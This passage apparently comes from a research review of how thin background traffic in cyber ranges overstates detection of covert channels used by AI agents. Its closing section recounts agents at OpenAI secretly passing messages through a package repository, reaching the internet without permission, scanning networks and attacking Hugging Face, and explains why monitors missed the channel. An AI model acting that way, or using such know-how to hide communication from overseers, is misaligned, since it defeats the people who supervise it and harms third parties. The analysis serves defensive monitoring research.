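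Some simulation artefacts came from the attacks. Hostile packets often had a time-to-live value one lower than that of harmless packets, and Mahoney and Chan believe this was because Lincoln Laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different physical machines. A simulated flood attack also contained checksum errors that the genuine attack would not have produced. A modern range could easily repeat the time-to-live fault if it runs AI agents on one kind of virtual machine and simulated users on another. A detector could then find the agents' messages by recognising the kind of machine that sent them.

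### What real traffic did to five detectors

To mix the traffic, Mahoney and Chan shifted the timestamps of the real recordings so that the university server appeared to belong to the air base. They added one hour of real traffic to each simulated hour and left the attacks and the simulated users in place. There was no need to remove the simulated users, because adding traffic cannot make a field less varied. If a field takes $r_S$ distinct values in the simulated traffic and $r_R$ in the real traffic, the number in the mixture satisfies

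$$\max(r_S, r_R) \le r_M \le r_S + r_R.$$

For client addresses, the mixture is at least as varied as the real server's traffic, and the 29 simulated addresses hardly matter. The method works only where the real recordings contain relevant traffic. They contained a single server, so they could not be used to check whether the simulated destination addresses were realistic, and they had no traffic for one of the simulated login services.

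A detector could also have learned the real server and the simulated base as separate networks, and kept its false successes on the simulated one. To prevent this, the researchers changed the detectors' rules or reassigned addresses in the real traffic where necessary. The table compares the adapted detectors on the same trimmed recordings, with and without real traffic. The researchers allowed four of the detectors 100 false alarms each over the ten test days, and allowed 200 for SPADE, which found few attacks.

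| Detector | Attacks found, simulated traffic only | Attacks found, real traffic added | Legitimate detections, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE (setting that uses client addresses) | 6 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 23 | 31, 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 12 | 16, 10 |
| LERAD (average for simulated traffic) | 87 | 30 | 49, 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 41 | 61, 27 |

Mahoney and Chan counted a detection as legitimate if the feature that triggered it made sense for that attack. An unfamiliar client address is reasonable evidence of an attack when someone is guessing passwords on a staff login service, but not when someone visits a public web server, where most clients are unfamiliar. In the simulation, even the web server had a small, fixed set of visitors, so any new one was probably an attacker. LERAD made 26 of its 87 detections from unfamiliar client addresses, and it lost all 26 once thousands of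 harmless new clients appeared. It kept 11 of its 14 detections from destination ports.

Artefacts account for only part of the loss. Thin background traffic also inflated detection where the detectors were using sensible evidence. PHAD, ALAD, LERAD and NETAD lost 207 detections in total, 76 of which had been legitimate by the researchers' own criteria. With real traffic present, unusual but harmless events used up more of the permitted false alarms. LERAD also tests its rules on the last tenth of its training data and discards any that raise an alarm there. It discarded 10% to 20% of its rules on simulated traffic and about half on mixed traffic.

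Other detectors might have lost less. Mahoney and Chan had written four of the five themselves and developed them on the simulated data, so these four probably depended on its peculiarities more than most detectors would. The trimmed mixture also contained nearly twice as many packets as the simulation alone, with the same allowance of false alarms. The experiment therefore increased the volume and variety of traffic together, and its results do not separate their effects.

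SPADE, the only detector from outside the team, provides the main contrary result. In its default setting, which uses only the destination address and port, it found eight attacks in the simulated traffic and nine, eight and seven when the researchers added three different samples of real traffic. The simulated ports seem to have been realistic, so adding real traffic barely reduced detection. The result is weaker evidence that the destination addresses were realistic, because the researchers had spread the university server's traffic at random over the four simulated victims.

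### What later datasets repaired and repeated

These experiments used traffic and software from around 2000, so their error rates do not apply to current detectors. Later benchmarks first increased the volume of traffic. A DARPA dataset from 2009 covers ten days and fills about 6.5 terabytes, more than a thousand times the daily traffic of its predecessor. Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos, in *DARPA-2009 Intrusion Detection Dataset Report*, found that its background was again synthetic and consisted of web browsing, mail and DNS lookups. They knew of Mahoney and Chan's findings but left checking for the same artefacts to future work. Their counts give some reason to suspect such artefacts, since more than 15,000 local addresses completed connections during the ten days, yet the site exchanged mail with only four outside mail servers.

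The choice of data is now much wider. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reviews 89 public datasets published up to 2023. Some contain recordings from working networks, others cover household devices or industrial equipment, and a few include real malware that researchers ran in a contained environment with internet access. Most still contain traffic that scripts produced in a laboratory, under simpler conditions than those of a real network. Some of the attacks are also unrealistic. Many of the denial-of-service attacks, for example, fail to make a service unavailable.

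Recordings from working networks also have problems. Network owners have to disguise addresses and remove message contents to protect users, and they may have to sample a busy link, which leaves some connections incomplete. Nobody can be certain that the traffic that looks harmless contains no attacks. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in their supposedly clean university traffic. They noted that hidden attacks in the training traffic could make a detector miss similar attacks later, so their results on mixed traffic may understate detection slightly.

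Goldschmidt and Chudá also criticise the usual practice of labelling traffic by the time of an attack and the addresses involved. An infected machine still produces ordinary traffic, and this method can label all of it hostile. In a test of replicating agents, the same mistake would be to label everything from an agent's machine as covert communication. A detector could then score well by flagging the agent's package downloads while missing every message the agent sends to other agents.

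### Disguised traffic on a campus

Studies of censorship come closer to covert channels. Some tools disguise connections to the Tor anonymity network so that a censor will not recognise and block them. In *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation* (2015), Wang, Dyer and colleagues built detectors that a censor could use against five such disguises. They used traffic from automated visits to the 5,000 most popular websites, with and without each disguise, from three combinations of computer and network. They then ran the detectors on almost a terabyte of real campus traffic, about 14 million connections.

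The campus traffic came from two academic departments in 2014, an earlier day of connections between the university and two large cloud providers, and the campus wireless network in 2010. The researchers treated every campus connection as harmless. The table gives false-positive rates for detectors that examined the first 30 packets of a connection. The combined campus rates are calculated from the researchers' counts of false alarms.

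| Disguise | Laboratory | All campus traffic | Departments, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking data (obfsproxy3) | 0.13% | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Random-looking data (obfsproxy4) | 0.19% | 0.29% | 0.06% |
| Imitated web requests (FTE) | 0.06% | 0.35% | 0.53% |
| Tunnel through Amazon's cloud (meek-amazon) | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.17% |
| Tunnel through Google's cloud (meek-google) | 0.08% | 0.006% | 0.07% |

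Campus traffic made three of the detectors worse overall, by factors of about 1.5 to six, and appeared to improve the other two, the detectors for the Google and Amazon tunnels. Both tunnels look like encrypted web connections, so a detector is most likely to confuse them with other encrypted web connections. These made up 45% of the departments' connections in 2014 but only 5% and 13% in the older recordings. All but five of the 842 false alarms for the Google tunnel came from the 2014 recording, where the false alarm rate was about the same as in the laboratory. For the Amazon tunnel, the 2014 rate was twice the laboratory rate. The older recordings therefore lacked much of the relevant background traffic, although they came from real users.

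Even so, the detector in the Google result kept working when it was moved to a live network. The tunnel ran through a very popular platform, but popularity hides a channel only if the detector cannot tell the channel's behaviour from that of other users. Here the detector could, because the tunnel's connections had a pattern of packets that the platform's other users rarely produced.

The detection rates of 97% to 98% come from laboratory traffic, so the comparison is about false alarms at a fixed threshold. On the two departments' network, 0.98% of connections, or roughly 6,700 a day, triggered at least one of the five detectors. That many false alarms would have been hard to handle, so a defender would have had to raise the thresholds and lose some detections.

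### Harmless traffic that looked disguised

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler tests, whose errors are easier to explain. One test flagged connections whose data appeared random from the first packet, since most encrypted protocols begin with some readable text. In the laboratory, where the researchers compared disguised connections with three common protocols, the test raised at most one false alarm in any of ten trials. On campus it flagged 36,031 harmless connections, about 0.26% of the total. More than half were encrypted web connections. Another 1,275 used a streaming protocol that opens with 1,536 random bytes, so the test flagged every such connection. Adding more web visits to the laboratory comparison would not have exposed this fault, because the comparison contained no streaming.

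Another test came from earlier research on a tool that hid data in PDF files. The tool did not always produce valid files, so the researchers proposed flagging any file with a faulty internal index. Nobody had measured how often ordinary files would fail. Of 10,847 PDF files in the campus recordings, 43% did not pass as standard. Some came from faulty software, and others were incomplete because a browser had requested only part of the document. Mahoney and Chan found the same kind of irregularities in mail and web requests. Range builders can easily leave them out because nobody sets out to create them.

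Real traffic also helped the researchers improve a detector. A test for unusually random web addresses made no errors in the laboratory but flagged about 420,000 (4%) of some ten million addresses on campus. They added a check on address length, and only 264 false alarms remained. If they had tested only on clean laboratory traffic, they would have had no reason to look for this second check.

The variety of real systems can even make an imitation easier to spot. One disguise used a server that imitated an ordinary web server, and a defender could test it by sending several unusual requests. Wang and colleagues sent such requests to 9,320 popular websites. Only three answered in the same way as the disguised server, a false-positive rate of 0.03%, because real web servers departed from the standards in so many different ways.

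A separate experiment varied the machines that produced the traffic. When training and test traffic came from the same setting, the detectors found 99% of disguised connections with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Detectors trained on traffic from a Linux machine on the campus network found only 52% of the disguised connections from a Windows machine on a home network. Detectors trained on the Windows traffic found 57% of those from the Linux machine, and the false-positive rate rose to 12%. A range that creates all its machines from one template would not reveal this weakness, however many users it simulated.

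It is unclear how far the campus results apply elsewhere. In a mailing-list message named after the paper, *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, Winter (2015) doubted that college traffic could represent a whole country's. Winter expected a country to have more file sharing, as well as popular local websites and applications that the campus recordings might lack completely, and noted that the internet had changed since 2010. Differences within the campus support the objection. The obfsproxy4 detector's false-positive rate was 0.06% in the departments and 0.46% on the wireless network, a larger gap than between the laboratory and the campus as a whole.

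### Tunnels at an internet provider

Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, put a detector inside Merit, a regional internet provider in the United States that serves about a million people. A VPN, or virtual private network, carries a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, and OpenVPN is a common way to build one. Over a week in August 2021, the researchers analysed 125 terabytes of traffic, including about ten million connections long enough to judge.

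The researchers also created their own VPN connections inside the network, so they could measure detection and false alarms in the same place. The detector found 1,718 of 2,000 ordinary OpenVPN connections (86%) and 1,468 of 2,020 connections that VPN companies had tried to disguise (73%). It also flagged 3,638 connections in the provider's other traffic. The researchers found supporting evidence for 3,245 of these, such as a server certificate in the name of a VPN company. If the remaining 393 were all mistakes, the false-positive rate was 0.0039%.

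This is the strongest case of detection working on real traffic, and the detector's two stages explain much of its success. The first stage watched passing packets and flagged 75,850 connections. The second contacted the suspected servers and checked whether they responded like OpenVPN servers, which removed 95% of the flags. If only the 3,245 supported connections were genuine, the first stage alone had a false-positive rate of about 0.7%, similar to the combined rate of Wang and colleagues' detectors on campus. The second stage would help much less against agents that use a popular platform, such as a code-sharing site, because contacting the site would only confirm what kind of site it is.

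Xue and colleagues had also tuned the first stage on real traffic. They took a 45-minute sample of about 220,000 connections from the provider and tried different limits on how many packets the detector examined. It flagged over 62,000 connections with the shortest limits and only 322 with the longest, 200 packets. They chose 100 packets, which gave nearly the same precision as 200 and an earlier decision. On a range with little harmless traffic, a much shorter limit might have looked just as good, and the team would probably have chosen it for its speed.

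Earlier machine-learning detectors of VPN traffic had false-positive rates of 1.4% to 5.5%, and researchers had tested most detectors of this type on a synthetic dataset. The comparison shows that a good detector on a working network can raise fewer false alarms than a poor one in a laboratory. It does not show that real traffic makes detection easier, because the earlier detectors worked differently.

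The commentary *Tracing the Network Traffic Fingerprinting Techniques of OpenVPN* says that any credible experiment on real-world traffic analysis requires a partnership with a provider. This is probably right for claims about what a country or a provider could detect, but the requirement is too strict for a team that wants to find artefacts in its own range. Mahoney and Chan exposed most of the faults in the 1999 data with recordings from one department's server.

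### Harmless traffic that repeats

Of the 3,638 connections that Xue and colleagues' detector flagged, 2,580 ran between the same two machines. One of them opened a new connection every four minutes, day and night. The researchers concluded from its network name and the other machine's certificate that it was a smart locker at a private university, reporting to the company that managed it. The alerts were correct in that the locker did seem to use OpenVPN. For an analyst looking for hidden agents, however, all 2,580 of them, 71% of the total, would have been false alarms.

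One exception for the locker would have removed them all. Many of the false alarms on Wang and colleagues' campus were similarly concentrated. Just 685 destinations accounted for 90% of the encrypted web connections that the test for random-looking data wrongly flagged. A detector's false-positive rate in its first week on a working network may therefore overstate the long-term burden, because analysts learn which sources to ignore. However, each exception also exempts some traffic from the detector's checks. Operators of a range without such devices cannot discover which exceptions they would need, or how many covert channels they would miss as a result.

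Repetition matters because malware often contacts its command server at regular intervals, which is called beaconing. Harmless programs do the same when they check for updates. In *BAYWATCH*, Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) looked for malicious beaconing in five months of web records from a company with more than 130,000 devices. The records held over 30 billion events, or roughly 1,500 per device per day. On a network of that size, regular timing was useful only in combination with other evidence, and the researchers needed eight successive filtering steps to remove the legitimate repetition and leave a set of cases for closer investigation. They report that the method reliably exposed malicious beaconing that conventional security tools might overlook.

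A closed range usually has few update checks and little telemetry, so regular timing looks far more informative there. Suppose each of the 500 machines in the invented office runs six harmless programs that contact a server on a timer, and ten agent channels do the same. A detector that flags every regular connection finds all ten channels but also flags 3,000 harmless connections, so its precision is 0.3%. On a range with the same ten channels and none of the harmless programs, its precision is 100%. Raising the threshold would not help in the office. A program on a timer is likely to be more regular than an agent that sends a message when it finishes a task, so a stricter test would discard the agents first.

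## What current cyber ranges for AI agents contain, and what their detection results show

The 1999 evaluation simulated an air base attacked by people using scripts. In 2026, several research groups built or adapted ranges for AI agents. Many of their results concern attack, and the few that concern detection depend at least as much on how the attackers behaved as on how much background traffic the range carried.

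Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released a worm driven by a language model on a simulated company network of 33 machines. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. Air and colleagues ran most of their replication experiments on two containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate machines. Their most realistic run used a chain of four virtual machines on three continents. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. The best of six AI systems completed 31.7% of the tasks that began from a foothold inside one of these networks.

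Four other studies looked at defence. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) set AI defenders against AI attackers. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad et al., 2026) tested automated defenders on Crate, a Swedish Defence Research Agency range. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) ran attacks on a small Windows network protected by a commercial security product. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave language models recorded event logs to search, with no live network.

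| Study | Machines | Users and services | Monitoring | Detection and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | 33 | Servers, workstations and connected devices | Network controls for containment | Main results concern spread |
| Air and colleagues | 2 per run, 4 in the longest chain | One web application per target | No defences on the targets | Main results concern replication |
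| Liu and colleagues | 156 in 8 ranges | Company services such as wikis | Honeypots and host defences in some ranges | Agents set off honeypots; main results concern attack |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | 6 and 30; about 15 and 20 | Mail and web servers; simulated users and imitation cloud services not reported | Log collection and endpoint monitoring (Wazuh, Velociraptor) on the ranges of 15 and 20 | First detection after 20 minutes to 2 hours, or never; false alarms not reported |
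| Nyberg and colleagues | 37 | 16 simulated users, mail, internal web pages; imitation cloud services not reported | Wazuh, with network and host logs | Detection rate not reported; false-alert probability 1.7% without users, 3.3% with them |
| Prinos and Brush | 8 | No interactive users; imitation cloud services not reported | Microsoft Defender XDR | 86–100% of joined records show a detection; overall false-alarm rate not reported |
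| Chona and colleagues | Recorded logs | 75,000–135,000 records per test | Windows event logs | Best model flagged 3.8% of malicious events |

Of the three studies that put defenders or defensive products on a live network, only the one on Crate reports simulated users. None of the three describes a stand-in for cloud storage, a code repository, a chat tool or an AI model interface, so their networks probably carried very little traffic to such platforms. The studies also don't give a detection rate and a false-positive rate at the same alert threshold, and both are needed to calculate how far a result would fall on a working network.

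### AI defenders against a noisy attacker

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attack several networks without opposition, then repeated some of the attacks with AI defenders present. In their summary, they report attacker success of 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them. The 55% comes from a company network of about 20 machines, where the attacker took over 6 machines instead of 11.

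Some defended runs went worse than that range suggests. On the 30-machine network, an undefended attacker captured 20 of 30 flags (files that mark success). With one defender on a single machine, the attacker captured 18 to 21. On the company network, a smaller defending model lost 11 of the 13 machines the attacker had discovered, the same number as with no defender.

The attacker's success is also a poor measure of detection. On the networks of six and 30 machines, the most effective defenders kept the attacker from capturing any flags by blocking almost all connections before it could establish itself. On the larger network, this made every server unreachable. An office could not work like that, but in a range without users the outage disrupts nobody's work. Hicks and colleagues warn that defenders trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal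 traffic.

The four defended runs on the commercial scenarios come closer to testing detection. One scenario was the company network, and the other linked a healthcare provider to a government agency. The defenders had full documentation, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start.

| Scenario and defending model | First detection | Containment | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | Never | 6 of 13 |
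| Company, smaller model | About 20 minutes | Never | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations, Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes later | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations, smaller model | Never | Never | 0 of 15 |

Detection led to containment in only one of the four. In the last run, the attacker scanned the outward-facing mail servers for more than four hours without the defender noticing. The defender was watching the internal network and had written rules for Windows techniques, while the attacker used Linux tools. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins kept the attacker out. The 20-minute detection is also doubtful. It was based on connections from a suspicious part of the network, and the paper reports that the defender's early block there stopped connections from monitoring agents. If those connections were the range's own monitoring traffic, the defender had reacted to harmless traffic.

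The attacks the defenders noticed were conspicuous. The 32-minute detection followed 4,157 alerts, and the two-hour one involved 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. The researchers had told the attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it kept scanning ports and trying passwords. They conclude that their evaluation "likely overestimates defender detection effectiveness" and leave open whether prompting alone can make such agents stealthy.

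The overestimate could be even larger for covert channels, because the defenders had no messages between agents to find. The attackers worked as a team with a shared channel, but they all operated from one attack machine, so their messages probably never crossed the monitored network. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) prints an operator's instruction for a similar scenario, with a hospital and an immigration service, which also tells the agents to work only from one machine and to save what they learn in files for their teammates.

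### Sixteen simulated users double the false alerts

Of these studies, the Crate experiment comes closest to directly testing the effect of background activity. Nyberg and colleagues ran the same network, attacker and defenders with and without simulated users. The attacker, Lore, was an automated tool that combines machine-learning models with fixed rules and is not a language model. A defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

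Each of the 16 client machines had a simulated user, a program that operated the machine's own applications on a fixed schedule. The users exchanged mail, opened internal web pages and files, and worked on other machines through remote desktop software. Occasionally, a simulated administrator connected to a machine and ran commands with remote-control tools that intruders also often use. The simulated users could originally switch machines back on, but the researchers removed this realistic behavior because it kept undoing the defender's shutdowns.

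The team measured false alerts by running the network with no attacker or defender and counting every apparent attack step as an error. The system checked for new events every 30 seconds. The average probability of a false alert per check for each attack step was 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them. Over the 240 checks in a two-hour run, that is about four false alerts for each attack step without users and eight with them.

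Even with no agents or simulated users running, the network produced events, mostly from Windows processes such as the built-in antivirus program and from the Exchange software on the mail server. About half of the false-alert rate was present before any users were simulated. A team that leaves users out of its range may see a few false alarms and conclude that it has background activity, but it has only the part that machines generate by themselves.

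The false alerts strongly affected what the defenders did. The researchers penalized each defender for the machines the attacker controlled and for those the defender disabled. The table gives the average penalty when Lore followed a direct route to its target. Lower is better.

| Defender | Without simulated users | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule: respond to every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 |
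| Trained on accurate observations | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Trained with 1% errors in its observations | 3,214 | 5,812 |

Costs rose by 80% to 109% for the three defenders that acted, mainly because they shut down or isolated machines in response to harmless activity. The attacker also did somewhat better against two of them, perhaps because they were busy with false alerts. All three did worse than a defender that did nothing. Five people experienced in log analysis did the same job with users present, and the three who faced this version of the attacker averaged 2,956. They were much better at ignoring false alerts, although the group is too small to support strong conclusions about human analysts in general.

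When Lore explored the network more widely, adding users raised costs by only 5% to 14%. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker's scanning was already causing alerts on the client machines, much like those the users caused. Anyone who tested only against the noisier attacker might have concluded that simulated users hardly matter.

The study did not estimate how many attacks the alerts missed, and a technical fault kept the system from registering one kind of attack step. The 3.3% figure also does not describe a real office, because the 16 users followed schedules and never used an outside platform. A real workforce would probably produce more varied false alerts.

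### A commercial product and a pile of logs

Prinos and Brush used Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used product that watches individual machines and can block suspicious actions by itself. NodeZero, a commercial program that chains attacks together automatically, attacked the eight-machine lab 20 times. In the runs they compared, 86% to 100% of recorded events had some detection attached.

This probably does not show a high detection rate. One run had 4,260 events, although NodeZero generated only about 2,388 raw events in the entire campaign. The researchers had joined the attacker's records to the product's, so many of the events were presumably the product's own reports, which naturally contain detections.

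Results for individual rules were worse. One rule, meant to stop programs from stealing the login credentials that Windows keeps in memory, fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts to extract credentials. Prinos and Brush checked which programs had triggered the rule and found that most or all were harmless, chiefly a standard Windows service process and the software agents of the cloud that hosted the lab. (Two passages of the paper break the 55 down differently.) The detection rate was therefore lower than the 15% a team would get by dividing the two counts. A second rule, against remote execution of commands, fired 47 times for 66 attempts, mostly on processes that the attacker had started.

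Neither rule recorded a block within a minute of a matching attack, but the product reports each process at most once an hour, so the timing does not show what the rules caught. Counting only the alerts during attacks would have credited the credential rule with detections it never made. Ordinary system activity triggered those alerts in a lab with no users, so an alert during a test may not come from the attacker even when background traffic is sparse.

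Security teams work in very different conditions. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of working security centres, where analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and only 0.01% related to real attacks. At that rate, two or three of every 24,000 alerts would relate to a real attack.

Chona and colleagues tested whether language models could find attacks in logs without hints. They took recordings of 106 attack procedures, shifted the times, disguised the names of machines and users, and asked the models to flag when malicious events occurred in a database of up to 135,000 log records. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average, and no model found them all in any run. Claude Opus 4.6 also did best in a later test of 11 models. Security Today (2026) reported that it found 46% of the attack evidence when averaged over the stages of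 an attack, ranging from 25% to 63% between stages. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show an improvement.

Opus 4.6 was also the defender that noticed an intruder within 32 minutes in the two-organisation scenario. This is compatible with its log search result, because a defender needs only one of several thousand failed logins to detect an attack, whereas the log search counted every malicious event. Finding a hidden link between agents is more like the log search, since knowing that an attack is under way does not tell the defender which of a machine's connections carries the agents' messages.

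### Easy detection that background traffic would not cure

Sparse background traffic makes a detector look better than it is because its operators can set a low alert threshold. These ranges also had other features that made agents easy to spot at almost any threshold, and adding simulated users would not have changed those features.

The agents in these tests had little reason to hide their activity. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no tools or instructions for covering its tracks or reducing its traffic, to avoid helping anyone build a stealthier one. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the worm would be easy to detect. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that models were not penalised for actions that would trigger alerts, so they had no reason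 to be quiet. Under these conditions, in spring 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI planned to add active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time response to future ranges. Those additions would give agents a reason to hide, but would not by themselves supply the ordinary traffic to hide in.

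A noisy agent can also hide the effect of thin background traffic. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the range could use a threshold of 3.090 while the working network needed 4.265. If a noisy agent's windows score 8 on average, the detector catches practically all of them at either threshold. If a quieter agent's windows average 3, the detector catches 46% in the range and only 10% on the network. Adding realistic traffic to a range with a noisy attacker might therefore leave its detection results almost unchanged, but that would not show that detection of a quiet channel would also be unaffected.

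Monitors can also be tuned too closely to the scenario. Nyberg and colleagues decided which alerts should count as which attack steps after watching Lore and the simulated users for a week on the same network. They acknowledge that this biases the mapping towards attacks they had already seen. A different attacker might set off rules they never mapped. Without such preparation, a defender can make mistakes like that of the smaller defending model, which wrote Windows rules against a Linux attacker. Testing a tuned monitor with realistic users would reveal excess false alarms, but finding the attacks it misses would require an unfamiliar attacker.

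A closed range also offers few services through which agents could communicate, so a defender can watch each one closely. Adding a code repository gives agents another route, but it hides their messages only if the range also has simulated users who work with it.

In most successful runs of the replication experiments by Air and colleagues, the agent copied the model's files directly from its own machine to the new one. In some, without anyone suggesting it, the agent worked out that the same files were publicly available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and downloaded them from there. A transfer of tens of gigabytes between two office computers is odd, but a download of the same size from Hugging Face may be routine in a company that develops AI software. The volume of data, which should make copying much easier to detect than messages, is weaker evidence in that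 case. A range would not reveal this difference unless it included such a platform and other people downloading from it.

Alerts from earlier attacks can also affect a product's later results. In the lab of Prinos and Brush, alerts from finished tests accumulated until Defender rated the machines as high-risk and automatically blocked much of the next attack. Some tests produced almost no results. The researchers had to clear old alerts and reset the risk scores between runs. A team that repeatedly attacks one range without doing this may be measuring detection on a network that the product has already flagged as compromised.

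### Why researchers keep ranges sparse

There are good reasons to leave simulated users out at first. Hicks and colleagues, whose workshop the Alan Turing Institute led, advise builders to start with the smallest problem that keeps the structure of the real one, and to add realism in stages once they understand it. But they also call for user activity as diverse and variable as real traffic, based on and checked against real logs or statistical models where possible, instead of simple scripts. They want monitoring data to have the noise and delays of real tools. A range that reports compromised machines directly from the simulation's internal state would give the defender information that no real office has.

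Repeatability is one reason for keeping a range small. Nyberg and colleagues restored the network from a saved copy before each of 134 runs, so every defender started from the same state. Prinos and Brush chose eight machines because they could observe every one, keep cloud costs moderate and finish an attack in one or two hours. They describe the lab as a controlled testbed, not an imitation of a whole company. Even at this size, the lab was not fully repeatable. In two baseline tests run two days apart, with the same settings and no added defences, Defender's automatic response blocked 111 actions in the first and 991 in the second.

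Cyber ranges also provide clean labels. On Crate, any alert raised while the attacker, Lore, was switched off was false, and Lore logged its own actions when it was on. Nobody can label traffic from a working network with that confidence. Mahoney and Chan's recordings, for example, were supposed to be clean but contained suspicious requests. Simulated users need not make the labels less reliable if their actions are logged too, as they were on Crate. But once users and agents share machines and accounts, it is harder to tell who caused a particular connection.

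The strongest argument for a quiet range is that it can show whether the equipment works at all, and there are several examples from Crate. In some early rounds Lore was malfunctioning, but the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until a defender that did nothing also succeeded. After that, they began each day by running the attacker alone. They did not notice during the entire evaluation that the machine from which Lore started had no monitoring software, so the defenders could not see anything that happened there. An early version of the command that isolated a machine also stopped the machine from sending alerts, so the defender could not see what happened on it next. Such faults would be even harder to find among the activity of hundreds of users.

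A simple check for covert channels is to send a known, harmless test message between two machines and see whether the sensor records the connection. If the sensor misses it on an otherwise quiet network, adding background traffic will not help. If the sensor records it, the team knows that the sensor works but has learned little about false alarms. Even 500 quiet windows with no false alarms are consistent with a false alarm rate of about 0.6% per window.

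A failure on a sparse range is usually more informative than a success, because a detector that misses a channel when almost nothing else is happening will probably miss it in an office too. The exception is a detector that learns each machine's normal behaviour, because it needs some weeks of ordinary activity before the agents arrive.

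## Agents and intruders using ordinary platforms outside the range

None of the range studies tested a detector against agents that passed messages to each other across the monitored network. Such a case arose by accident at OpenAI in 2026, when agents that the company meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a service they also needed for their ordinary work. The exchanges continued from May until July, with one short break, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face during that time. OpenAI later published a timeline of what the agents did, which alerts fired and how its staff responded.

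### Ten weeks of messages in a package repository

The agents ran in isolated containers with little or no access to the internet. They downloaded the software packages they needed from an internal repository, so every agent had a good reason to contact it, just as every developer in an office has a reason to contact a code-sharing site. Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same login for the repository.

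On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the repository asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents behind the later events were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do without them.

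| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What sensors or staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left the first notes | No recorded alert | None |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Activity continued |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A security tool reported a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network entry points in turn | Responders traced it to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
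| 4–5 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | An alert on 5 July, after the outage | Staff took the repository offline, withdrew the shared login and built a replacement |
| 8 July | Started a new message board, a day after testing resumed | No recorded alert | None |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security tool reported unusual identity-related calls | Staff stopped the test and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

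Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the July message board. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each and 13,000 a day. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

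These counts are approximate. The investigators had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, but a small fraction of the communication was missing. The transcripts were also so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### What set off the alerts

All three alerts came from side effects. The first followed scanning, the second a service failure, and the third unusual use of the repository's access rights. OpenAI attributes the outage to sustained heavy activity, which may have included messages, but nobody at the time discovered a message through a sensor alert about it. Agents that exchanged as many messages without scanning or breaking anything might have set off no alert.

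Some of the facts are consistent with ordinary package traffic having hidden the channel, but they do not establish it. The messages went to an approved destination, so an allow-list could not have flagged them. A per-account baseline would have helped little, because thousands of agents shared one account. According to METR, agents needed only the permissions they already had for installing packages to post on the July board, so the messages themselves involved no intrusion for a detector to find.

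The dates are evidence against this explanation for most of the delay. The alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note on 12 May. Staff had seen the message board by about the fourteenth day, and the 27 June responders identified it again. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. For about 54 days, at least one team knew about the board, but the company as a whole did not act on that knowledge. Less background traffic or a lower alert threshold would not have made a difference during that period.

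OpenAI may also have received earlier warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time.

The second message board is better evidence of a missed channel. It ran from 8 July, and OpenAI does not record anyone noticing it before the alert 11 days later. But OpenAI describes no detector for messages between agents. Without one, a channel would go unnoticed even on a network with no other traffic, so the miss may have had nothing to do with background traffic.

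OpenAI's test environment also differed from an office. Most of the repository's traffic presumably came from the agents, which had only one legitimate use for it, so the traffic was heavy but had little variety. A simple rule that flagged any agent adding its own material might have worked well there. In a software company, the same rule would constantly raise false alarms, because developers and their build tools add material to repositories all day.

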